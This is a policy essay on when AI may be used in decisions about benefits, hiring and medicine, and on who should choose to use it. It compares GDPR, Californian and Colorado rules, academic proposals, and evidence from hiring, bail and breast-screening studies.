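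The ruling suggests that a drafter should look for the step that settles the outcome, which may come well before the last person handles the case. But "draws strongly" is vague. It plainly covers a bank that refuses 97% of people with low scores, but it might not cover one that refuses 60% of them and also looks at income. The case also involved two organisations, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when an agency runs the scoring software itself and its own staff act on the result.

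The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The act also loosened the restrictions, so organisations may now make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which would matter for a British benefits agency because disability claims contain health data.

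In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller relaxation, which would let a company use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead. This is close to the opposite of a default against using AI, because a person's availability would no longer count against automating the decision.

California's privacy agency started with a broad test and narrowed it. In 2023 it proposed to cover any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to National Law Review. The next draft covered systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other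 information, and have authority to change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* objected that companies may now claim that humans are monitoring decisions when the monitoring is in name only. The three conditions partly address this objection, since a caseworker who looks only at the score fails the second one, but they do not require her ever to disagree with the score.

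### When the AI only influences the decision

Colorado's act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or "constraining". A system can still meet this test when a human makes the final decision. The state's attorney general may write rules to clarify the phrase, including presumptions and examples.

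An agency that wanted to avoid Colorado's test would do better to relabel its tool. The act exempts a tool that someone uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. This exemption makes less sense now that summaries can do harm. Suppose a language model condenses an 80-page medical file to one page and leaves out a consultant's letter. A caseworker who reads only that page may refuse a claim that she would have approved if she had seen the letter, even though the tool gave no score or recommendation.

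The act partly addresses this elsewhere, because its separate exemption for *actions* that summarise information applies only if the system produces no inference that materially influences the outcome. A drafter could put that condition on every exemption of this kind. Requiring the caseworker to open the original file before refusing would also help, since nobody can tell from a summary what it leaves out.

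### "Primarily relies": California's SB 947

SB 947 governs how California employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a bill-tracking page, an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on the output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the human cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

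The law does not define "primarily relies". Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) predicts that the phrase will be the main point of dispute in early enforcement. At least three readings seem possible. Suppose a warehouse manager dismisses a worker because of a low productivity score, some late arrivals and a supervisor's complaint. If asked, the manager would say that the score counted for 40% of the decision and the other two reasons for 30% each.

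- If "primarily" means more than everything else together, the manager did not primarily rely on the score.
- If it means more than any other single reason, he did.
- If it means that he would have decided differently without the score, the percentages don't settle it. He did if the lateness and the complaint would only have earned the worker a warning.

The third reading seems best for a choice requirement, because it depends on whether the AI changed what happened to someone. It is also the hardest to prove, but the law helps. Once someone has demonstrated in a civil action or administrative proceeding that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

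But the worker may never get that far, because an employer has to give notice of a system only if it primarily relied on the output. An employer that concludes it did not can stay silent, and the worker then has little reason to suspect that there was a score.

Corroboration may also be easy, because the human may use the same data "that was collected or used to produce" the output. In the warehouse, a supervisor could corroborate the dismissal by confirming that the scanner logs show few packages that week, even though the logs might not show that the worker spent two of those days helping an injured colleague. An earlier version of the bill was stricter. In June 2026, it required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

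Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), it would have required employers to notify workers at least 30 days before first using a system for employment decisions, tell job applicants if they used one in hiring, and keep an updated list of every system in use. The bill also covered independent contractors. In his veto message, quoted by National Law Review, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

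SB 947 dropped all of these provisions. Some were probably too broad, since SB 7 counted assigning tasks as an employment-related decision. Losing the list of systems matters more for a choice requirement, because an employer can hardly have deliberately chosen to use a system it doesn't know it has.

SB 947's definition of the technology covers computation that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. If a manager asks a chatbot whether to dismiss someone and gets three pages of argument, the employer could claim that this isn't simplified output. A court might well find that the pages contain a recommendation, but a drafter can avoid the dispute by leaving out "simplified".

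### Measuring how much an output contributes

A large institution could measure its reliance and not have to argue about the word. Suppose the benefits system recommends refusal on 400 claims, and the agency hides the recommendation from caseworkers on a random 200 of them. Caseworkers who see the recommendation refuse 190 of their 200, or 95%. If the others refuse 180, the recommendation changed the result in about 5% of the claims. If the others refuse only 110, it changed about 40%. (These are net figures. A recommendation could push some claims each way.)

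In both versions, staff who can see the system's answer agree with it 95% of the time, but they may agree because the claims are easy, so a high rate of agreement does not show that they depend on the system. A rule could define an institution as primarily relying on a system if hiding the output would change more than, say, one decision in ten.

The threshold is arbitrary, and an employer that dismisses five people a year cannot run the trial. It could instead have the manager write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before seeing the AI's output. If the final decision differs, the output probably changed it. This adds work to every case, but not much in total for a handful of dismissals a year.

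### Four cases

The table applies each test of contribution and assumes the decision is on the relevant law's list of subjects. The entries are interpretations of the laws' wording, and courts could reach different results. The Colorado test and both California tests have not yet taken effect.

| Case | GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | California privacy rules | Colorado: "materially influence" | SB 947: "primarily relies" |
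|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score that staff always follow | Probably covered | Covered unless staff analyse the file themselves | Covered | Probably covered |
| A ranking that hides most applicants | Arguable for those whom nobody reads | Arguable for those whom nobody reads | Covered | Probably covered |
| A refusal letter that AI drafts after a person decides | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
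| An alert that opens an investigation | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Arguable | Arguable |

A caseworker might understand the system's score, read the claimant's file and have full authority to overrule the system, yet never do so. That would probably be enough human involvement to put the decision outside California's privacy rules. A broader rule could cover any decision in which staff nearly always agree with the system, but it would also cover cases where they agree because the claims are easy and the system is right. The trial with hidden recommendations distinguishes those cases from ones where staff merely defer to the system.

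Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, software ranks them, and recruiters read the top 100 and hire one person. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose whom to hire, but no human read the other 1,900 applications. Whether rejecting those 1,900 applicants was a "solely automated" decision depends on whether leaving an application unread counts as a decision. A drafter can settle this by stating that it does whenever the software's output means that nobody will consider the applicant.

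Of the tests, Colorado's most clearly covers the ranking of job candidates, although a supplier could try to use another exception. The act excludes "search" from consequential decisions, so the supplier could sell its ranking software as "candidate search". SB 947 would not apply because it does not cover hiring.

The broader test also has a drawback, because it would cover ordinary keyword searches. A recruiter who searches 2,000 applications for "forklift licence" leaves most of them unread, but few people would want to require a signed order before each such search. The search may differ from AI screening because the recruiter chose the criterion and knows what it is, so a rule could exempt filters whose criteria a person set and can state.

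Letting software write a refusal letter seems harmless when a caseworker has already read the file and decided to refuse. Colorado exempts both drafting tools and the communication of decisions. But if the software drafts the letter before anyone has decided, the draft is effectively a recommendation to refuse. The caseworker then has to do extra work to approve the claim, when she could refuse it just by pressing "send".

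The exemption should therefore apply only where a person recorded the outcome before the AI drafted the letter. Even then, the letter might give reasons that the caseworker never had, which would mislead a claimant who wants to appeal. Extending the choice requirement to all drafting would address this, but it would also cover every spelling correction and translated paragraph. It is simpler to make the caseworker responsible for the reasons in the letter.

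Suppose an AI system flags 400 of 10,000 benefits claims as possible fraud, investigators visit those claimants, and 30 lose their benefits. The flags determine who gets investigated. Other claimants who did the same thing as the 30 may keep their benefits because the system didn't flag them, and the remaining 370 were investigated even though they did nothing wrong. Yet under most tests, these decisions count as human because people gathered the evidence and decided. Colorado goes further and excludes fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision, however much the AI contributes.

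An alert that prompts an investigation should count as part of a decision if the agency stops payments while it investigates, because the alert has already cost the claimant money. It probably shouldn't count if an investigator only rereads the file. A test that covered every alert would include hospital alarms that warn nurses when a patient is deteriorating, and waiting for someone to choose to use the AI could kill the patient.

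How broad a test the drafter can use depends on who has to choose and how often. If the director may approve a hospital's alarm or an agency's fraud alert once for a whole class of cases, a broad test requires only a few meetings. If the operator must choose each time, the same test could lead to thousands of interruptions a month. So it makes sense to use a broad test for the institution's choice and a narrow one for choices that staff must make in every case.

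### Decisions where nobody may choose AI

A rule can instead list decisions reserved for people, so that even a careful choice to use AI for them breaks the rule. California's AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, includes an ordinary test of AI's contribution to a decision and also reserves decisions in this way.

The bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI output informs a patient's care. The April version was stronger. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it required providers to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the output, and that a professional actually exercised judgment when approving a decision based on it. A doctor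 who has four minutes for each patient and sees a treatment already selected on the screen may be able to exercise independent judgment but not do so.

The reservation is firmer, barring these providers from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves to licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. California already has rules about which tasks need a licence, so the legislature did not have to write a new list or argue over which medical decisions require wisdom. But the word "independently" brings back the question of contribution, because a clinic could argue that the system did not act independently if a doctor signs whatever it proposes.

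The AI Act similarly prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A drafter who wants a complete ban has to leave out words like "solely" and "independently" and accept that the ban will cover some uses in which AI plays a small part.

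The best-known decision reserved for humans is the launch of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both are political commitments, not treaties. Neither has a system for checking compliance, and neither binds Russia.

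The difference in wording matters for the same reason the fraud alert does. A president could personally decide to launch, within a few minutes, because an AI warning system reported incoming missiles. That would arguably satisfy the 2024 statement. The 2022 commitment also covers the warning system because it includes the word "informing", although "human involvement" in a warning might mean only that an officer passes it on.

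States have agreed on much less about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further consultations. A separate group of government experts in Geneva has been working on elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest.

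US policy on autonomous weapons is closer to a choice requirement than to a ban. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, so identifiable people have to choose each step. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It also exempts some defensive systems from the senior review, including human-supervised systems that intercept attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. A complete ban on machines selecting targets would deprive people of these defences.

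## Deciding who makes the choice, and what happens if nobody does

The director of the benefits agency can learn how often the AI system is wrong across 10,000 claims, but she won't see the file of a particular claimant with a bad back. The caseworker has the file but probably doesn't know the system's error rate. The claimant knows how her back feels at the end of a day, but she may not know that the agency has an AI system.

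The director can refuse the system for the whole agency, while the other two can refuse it only for individual claims. Any of them might fail to choose, so there has to be a rule for what happens then.

### The institution: justify the system, then win approval

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that the institution should make the choice and defend it in public. To see what governments were doing instead, he collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions. Fourteen require that officials be free to depart from the output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which generally means that the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands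 it, and weighs other relevant information.

Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do this job. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would have released. Explaining the output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green sees a basic mismatch when an agency adopts an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

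Green also objects that the person overseeing a bad system makes it look safe and then takes the blame for it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The system's vendors blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief and the vendors responsible because they put the system into use.

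Under his proposal, an agency has to write a report before it uses an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, and the report has to show that the algorithm belongs there. He would rule out some uses completely, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, he asks about two things. One is how much discretion the decision needs, meaning judgment about how vague or conflicting goals apply to an individual. The other is how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the task at hand, is open to inspection, and meets a higher standard when errors would do more harm. The answers give four cells:

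| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, mostly or entirely. The algorithm helps only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely. | People decide, mostly or entirely. The algorithm helps only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. |

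In three of the four cells, people make the decision by default. At the benefits agency, a well-tested system could check whether a claimant earned less than the legal limit, so that task goes in the bottom left cell. The question of whether her pain prevents her from working probably belongs on the right, so caseworkers would decide it unless research showed that the system helped them.

If staff are going to use the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests that developers first watch laypeople use the tool in a lab, which is quick and cheap, and then practitioners. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

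The agency then publishes the report, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them. The agency cannot use the algorithm without approval, so if nobody chooses, staff continue to make the decisions.

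This is nearly a strict choice requirement, though it isn't called one. Its main weakness is that the test for choosing a cell doesn't take into account how good the staff are. An algorithm that gets 5% of disability claims wrong might fall short of the standard such claims deserve and be placed in the top row, even if staff get 8% wrong. Green does compare outcomes with and without the algorithm where people would use it, but only after human decisions have become the starting point. An agency could fix this by testing its staff on the same claims before it fills in the table.

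Public approval could also go badly. People who are too ill to work may find it hard to attend council meetings, and a community can reject a tool that was helping it, as Flint did with its pipe-finding model. Green acknowledges that getting robust public participation is an unsolved problem.

### Gatekeeping

Tatiana Cutts makes a related argument, that safeguarding requires gatekeeping, in a chapter of *Money, Power, and AI*, edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute. She would compare the tool with people working unaided, on how many errors each makes and whom those errors affect. If the tool does at least as well, officials should use it consistently and not adjust its predictions. If it does worse, they shouldn't use it. It doesn't help in either case to give officials a doubtful score and tell them to use their judgment, which is roughly what the Wisconsin Supreme Court did with COMPAS.

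Cutts adds that predictions about what a person will do should rest only on that person's own past actions, and only if the person had a fair chance to learn that those actions could count against them. Cutts's example is the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that some doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe strong painkillers. It counts sexual abuse before adolescence as a risk factor, but only for women. A patient can't avoid this by choosing differently. Cutts would have officials give predictions that use such facts no weight at all, rather than less weight.

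So at the benefits agency, a system that estimates what work a claimant can do would only have to pass the comparison with staff. But a score for how likely she is to commit fraud would fail if it used her brother's convictions, however accurate it was.

Cutts's either-or seems too strict about what staff can add. A caseworker may have a consultant's letter that the system never read, and following the system anyway would be perverse. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. That goes against most of the evidence he reviews, but it shows that people can sometimes compensate for a flawed tool. An agency shouldn't assume that its own staff can, so the exception is another reason to run Green's tests before adopting the system.

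### What governments ask of themselves

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes fairly close to a choice requirement. In the version in force in 2021, a federal department had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before launching a system, and publish the results. The assessment placed the system at one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a human had to make the final decision. At the top level, the department also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

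In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose and expected benefit. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases. Once the postponed rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems.

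All of these require someone to write down why the system is being used, but none gives the public a vote. Green argued in 2022 that existing policies assessed the algorithm but took people's role for granted, since none required an agency to test before deployment how people and the algorithm worked together.

An impact assessment can also fail because the staff who write it know which answer their director wants. She may have already promised the minister a faster service that depends on the system. Publishing the assessment helps, provided somebody outside the agency reads it and can delay the launch. Canada's approach gives ministers, who didn't buy the software, the final choice on the highest-impact systems, though ministers who want savings may not be much tougher than the agency.

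### The operator: a power to leave the system out

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer than most laws to giving operators a choice. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, so the article covers both choosing whether to use the system and reviewing its results. A separate article requires institutions that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

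Article 14 provides an opt-out, so it doesn't require the software to withhold the score until the caseworker asks for it. It also can't make opting out worthwhile, and two features of ordinary office work could easily stop her from doing so.

Targets can make it hard for people to decide without AI, even when nobody forbids it. Suppose a caseworker has 450 minutes a day for claims and a target of 30 claims. Each claim takes 15 minutes with the system's help and 45 without it, so she can just meet the target if she uses the system every time. If she decides four claims by hand, she will finish 22 that day, eight short. After a week of this, her manager will probably raise it with her.

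The other is blame. Suppose the system would get 30% of certain unusual claims wrong and she would get 15% wrong, so claimants are better off if she decides these herself. If her manager blames her for mistakes she makes alone but not for mistakes the system recommended, deciding without the system raises her risk of blame from zero to 15%. The Detroit case suggests that she may not be safe following the system either, because her superiors can still say she should have checked. She might reasonably conclude that her best defence is to do what everyone else does.

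Some agencies go further and make it harder to refuse the system than to accept it. Green mentions tools that staff can override only with a written justification and a supervisor's approval. The agencies have grounds for this, because overrides often make decisions worse. But a more neutral rule would ask staff for a short reason whether they follow the algorithm or override it.

Green's evidence gives agencies reason to doubt that operators will choose well, though most of it is about people who had already seen an output and had to decide whether to follow it. A caseworker deciding whether to look at a score has a different task. The score can't sway her before she sees it, but she still has to guess which claims the system handles badly. The director has test results that could show which ones. If the director tells her that the system does poorly on rare illnesses, the caseworker has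 more than a hunch to go on.

### The affected person: before the decision or after it

A claimant could have the right to opt in to the system (perhaps because it gives an answer in a day), opt out of it, or appeal to a person. An appeal is a form of review, but lawmakers often treat it as a substitute for a choice.

California's privacy rules let people opt out of automated decision-making only "in certain contexts", according to National Law Review. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There are also exceptions for hiring, for admission to schools and courses, and for assigning work and pay, as long as the technology is used only for that purpose, works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. So a job applicant rejected by software may have neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

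The advantage of an appeal is that the claimant already knows the result, so only people with a complaint have to do anything. With an opt-out, she has to choose a method before she knows what result either would give. The drawback of an appeal is that she has to act after the harm has happened. Green found a right to human intervention in twelve of the policies he surveyed, but he points out that many people won't have the means or the knowledge to use it, and that a remedy can be slow.

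The losses could be large. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 400 claimants in a month, a quarter of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of the refusals appealed. Then 80 people get their money late and 320 don't get it. An agency that looked only at its appeals would see reviewers catching most of the errors.

An opt-out can fail because the alternative is too slow. If the system answers in a day and a caseworker takes four months, someone who is behind on her rent can't realistically ask for the caseworker. A right to opt out is worth little unless the agency keeps enough caseworkers to decide those claims in a reasonable time. If few people opt out, the agency will be tempted to cut those caseworkers.

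She also has to know about the system, because nobody can opt out of one they haven't heard of. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. When the researchers disclosed that AI would match people to employers, participation was about a quarter lower than when they said that humans would do it, or didn't say who would. People who are told nothing seem to respond much as if a human were doing the matching, so an employer who wants applicants has some reason not to mention the AI. Those jobseekers could also refuse by not taking part, which somebody who needs disability benefit can't do.

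### When job applicants could choose an AI interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what people do when they are given a real choice. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between 7 March and 7 June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 could choose.

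The AI interviews followed the same guide as the human ones. Each began with a disclosure that the interviewer was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the scores before deciding whether to make an offer.

The applicants whom the firm assigned to AI did somewhat better:

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
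|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Most of the firm's own recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, only 15% predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, and 36% predicted fewer. One possible explanation, based on the transcripts, is that half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. A later version by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) reports that the workers hired through AI interviews were also no less productive. However, 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems with the AI disrupted another 7%.

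In the group given a choice, 78% of those who chose picked the AI. The share was 69.3% among in-person applicants and 81.6% among remote applicants.

The trial was large and properly randomised, so the comparison of outcomes is strong evidence about this firm. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the trial covered only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job, which limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the firm after the study, although he and Henkel say the firm had no role in the analysis.

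### What their choice says about consent

In the experiment, 78% of applicants offered the choice picked an AI interviewer over a human one, which weakens the argument that affected people obviously want a human. But every applicant knew that a human would make the hiring decision, so those who picked AI were agreeing only to let it ask the questions. They might have chosen differently if the AI had been deciding whom to hire.

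Convenience probably explains much of the choice, since applicants could take an AI interview as soon as they got the invitation but had to wait longer for a recruiter. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, 65% of respondents in the choice group who expected AI to affect them badly at work had still chosen the AI interviewer. It's hard to read that as an endorsement of AI, because they may have wanted the job soon.

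An applicant who needs work might also worry about how her answer will look. In the in-person interviews, recruiters asked the question themselves, so they knew who had chosen AI when they later judged the applicants. Some applicants might have chosen AI to seem easygoing, while others might have chosen the recruiter because saying no in person felt awkward. The experiment can't separate these pressures from what people actually preferred.

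Applicants have some reason to worry about how choosing AI looks. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises later work by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used the experiment's data to model what happens when a firm treats the choice as information about the applicant. In the experiment, applicants who chose AI scored a little lower than those who chose a human, with 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 for reasoning. A firm that noticed this could hold the choice of AI against people.

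In the model, applicants gain from having a choice of interviewer if the firm ignores their choice, because it hires more of them, including some who are poor matches. If the firm takes their choice into account and applicants don't realise, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. Even when everyone knows the choice counts, weak applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. These results come from a model, not observed hiring, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means a right to choose can harm some of the people it is meant to protect.

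A rule could deal with much of this by hiding the choice from whoever makes the decision. The firm did this for remote applicants: recruiters couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen the interviewer or been assigned one. A benefits agency would have a similar reason to hide the choice, since an official might otherwise suspect that a claimant who insists on a human has something to hide.

### When nobody answers

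Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors, and randomly varied the default. 42% ended up as donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default.

The answers were hypothetical and concerned organ donation, so the numbers for disability claims would probably differ. But if claimants behaved the same way, the agency would process 4,200 of every 10,000 claims with AI under an opt-in form and 8,200 under an opt-out form. It could then tell the minister that most claimants reject the system or that most accept it, depending on which form it used.

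The figure for people who had no default suggests that the opt-in default led about half of the willing donors not to donate. A default against AI could similarly exclude many claimants who would have said yes to the system if asked. When defaults and direct questions produce very different results, the direct question seems a better guide to what people want, as long as they understand it.

The interview experiment offers a weaker hint in the same direction. If remote applicants didn't reply to the invitation in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked, and asked them to choose. Remote applicants chose AI 12 percentage points more often than those who applied in person. But applying from home differs from walking into an office in many other ways, and Jabarian and Henkel did not randomise who got the call, so the call may explain little of the difference.

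Some people don't choose even when asked directly. In the choice group, 317 of the 13,396 applicants (about 2.4%) never did. The same share of the benefits agency's claims would be around 240 a month. Some of those claimants will be too ill to open the letter, so throwing out their claims would be cruel.

A claimant who doesn't answer hasn't refused anything, and what happens to her claim should depend on whether the agency has made its own choice properly. If the director has tested the staff and the system on similar claims and approved whichever did better, the agency can use that for her claim and let her appeal. If nobody has tested anything, a caseworker should decide. The director's silence is different, because she has the time and staff to find out which does better, and her inaction affects every claim. It makes sense to keep the system off until she decides, provided she has a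 deadline.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Who chooses, and how | If nobody acts | Protection it gives | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution, under Green's proposal | Staff decide | Tests and public approval come before use | Staff errors continue during the delay, and few affected people take part |
| Institution, through its own impact assessment | The system stays off until the assessment is finished | A record of why the agency wanted the system | The people who want the system assess it |
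| Operator, under Article 14 | The system stays in use | Someone who knows the case can leave the system out | Targets and blame make the power too costly to use |
| Affected person, by opting in | A person decides | No AI without a request | People who would gain never ask |
| Affected person, by opting out | The system decides | Those who object can avoid it | People don't know about the system, or can't wait for a human |
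| Affected person, by answering a direct question | The rule needs a fallback | The answer is closer to what she wants | The decision-maker holds the answer against her |
| Affected person, by appealing afterwards | The system's decision stands | A person can correct an error | Most people with a wrong decision may not appeal |

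## Estimating what is gained and lost by holding AI back

Keeping a system off until someone chooses it does little harm if the system is bad and a lot if it is good. The director of the benefits agency therefore needs to estimate how many errors the system would avoid in normal use and how many it would add if it failed badly. Researchers have measured the errors avoided fairly well for some kinds of decisions. The evidence on bad failures comes mostly from disasters, and nobody knows how many systems ran without trouble for each one.

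INFORMS's *Resetting the Conventional Wisdom* (2022) also recommends comparing AI's biases with those of the process it would replace, although the article promotes particular vendors' products.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well in all but one. Grove and colleagues later did the same for 136 studies. According to University of Minnesota course notes, the formula did better in 63 of them, the experts did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65.

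Clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference to the formulas' advantage. That advantage was larger in studies that included an interview, which counts against the hope that a caseworker learns more by talking to a claimant. The clinicians who outperformed the formula tended to have more information than it had, which supports letting a caseworker read the consultant's letter more than it supports an interview.

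These results don't carry over to every field. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that such rules rarely beat doctors' own judgment at diagnosis. Usually one method missed fewer cases of disease and the other raised fewer false alarms.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail in New York City, where judges decide whether to jail people before trial. They estimated that using a machine-learning model could have cut pretrial crime, including missed court dates, by up to about 25% while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* adds that judges released about half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%.

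This was a simulation, and it had to work around missing data, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges may also care about things that the model doesn't predict. A later analysis by Ashesh Rambachan, described in Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions*, estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That is a large share, but the finding is weaker than a claim that the model beats most judges.

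### Breast screening with fewer radiologists

The best recent evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard screening or to screening in which AI scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

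*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January. They concern interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These matter because a system could find many harmless cancers at screening and still miss the dangerous ones. The table combines these results with the detection rates in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

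| | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI also reduced reading work by 44%. If AI-supported reading had worked equally well for the women in the comparison group, radiologists would have found about 70 more cancers among them at screening.

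The trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a modest increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 only just meets that standard. As Sánchez points out, the trial also did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), which could account for some of the 70.

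Results from routine screening also favour AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, in a study of 463,094 women. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

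MASAI began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began its own three-year trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women. There are reasons to repeat the test in a different screening service, but given what the Swedish women gained, it would be hard to call another three years without AI simply the cautious option. A trial is better than a plain delay because it uses the system on some people while gathering evidence.

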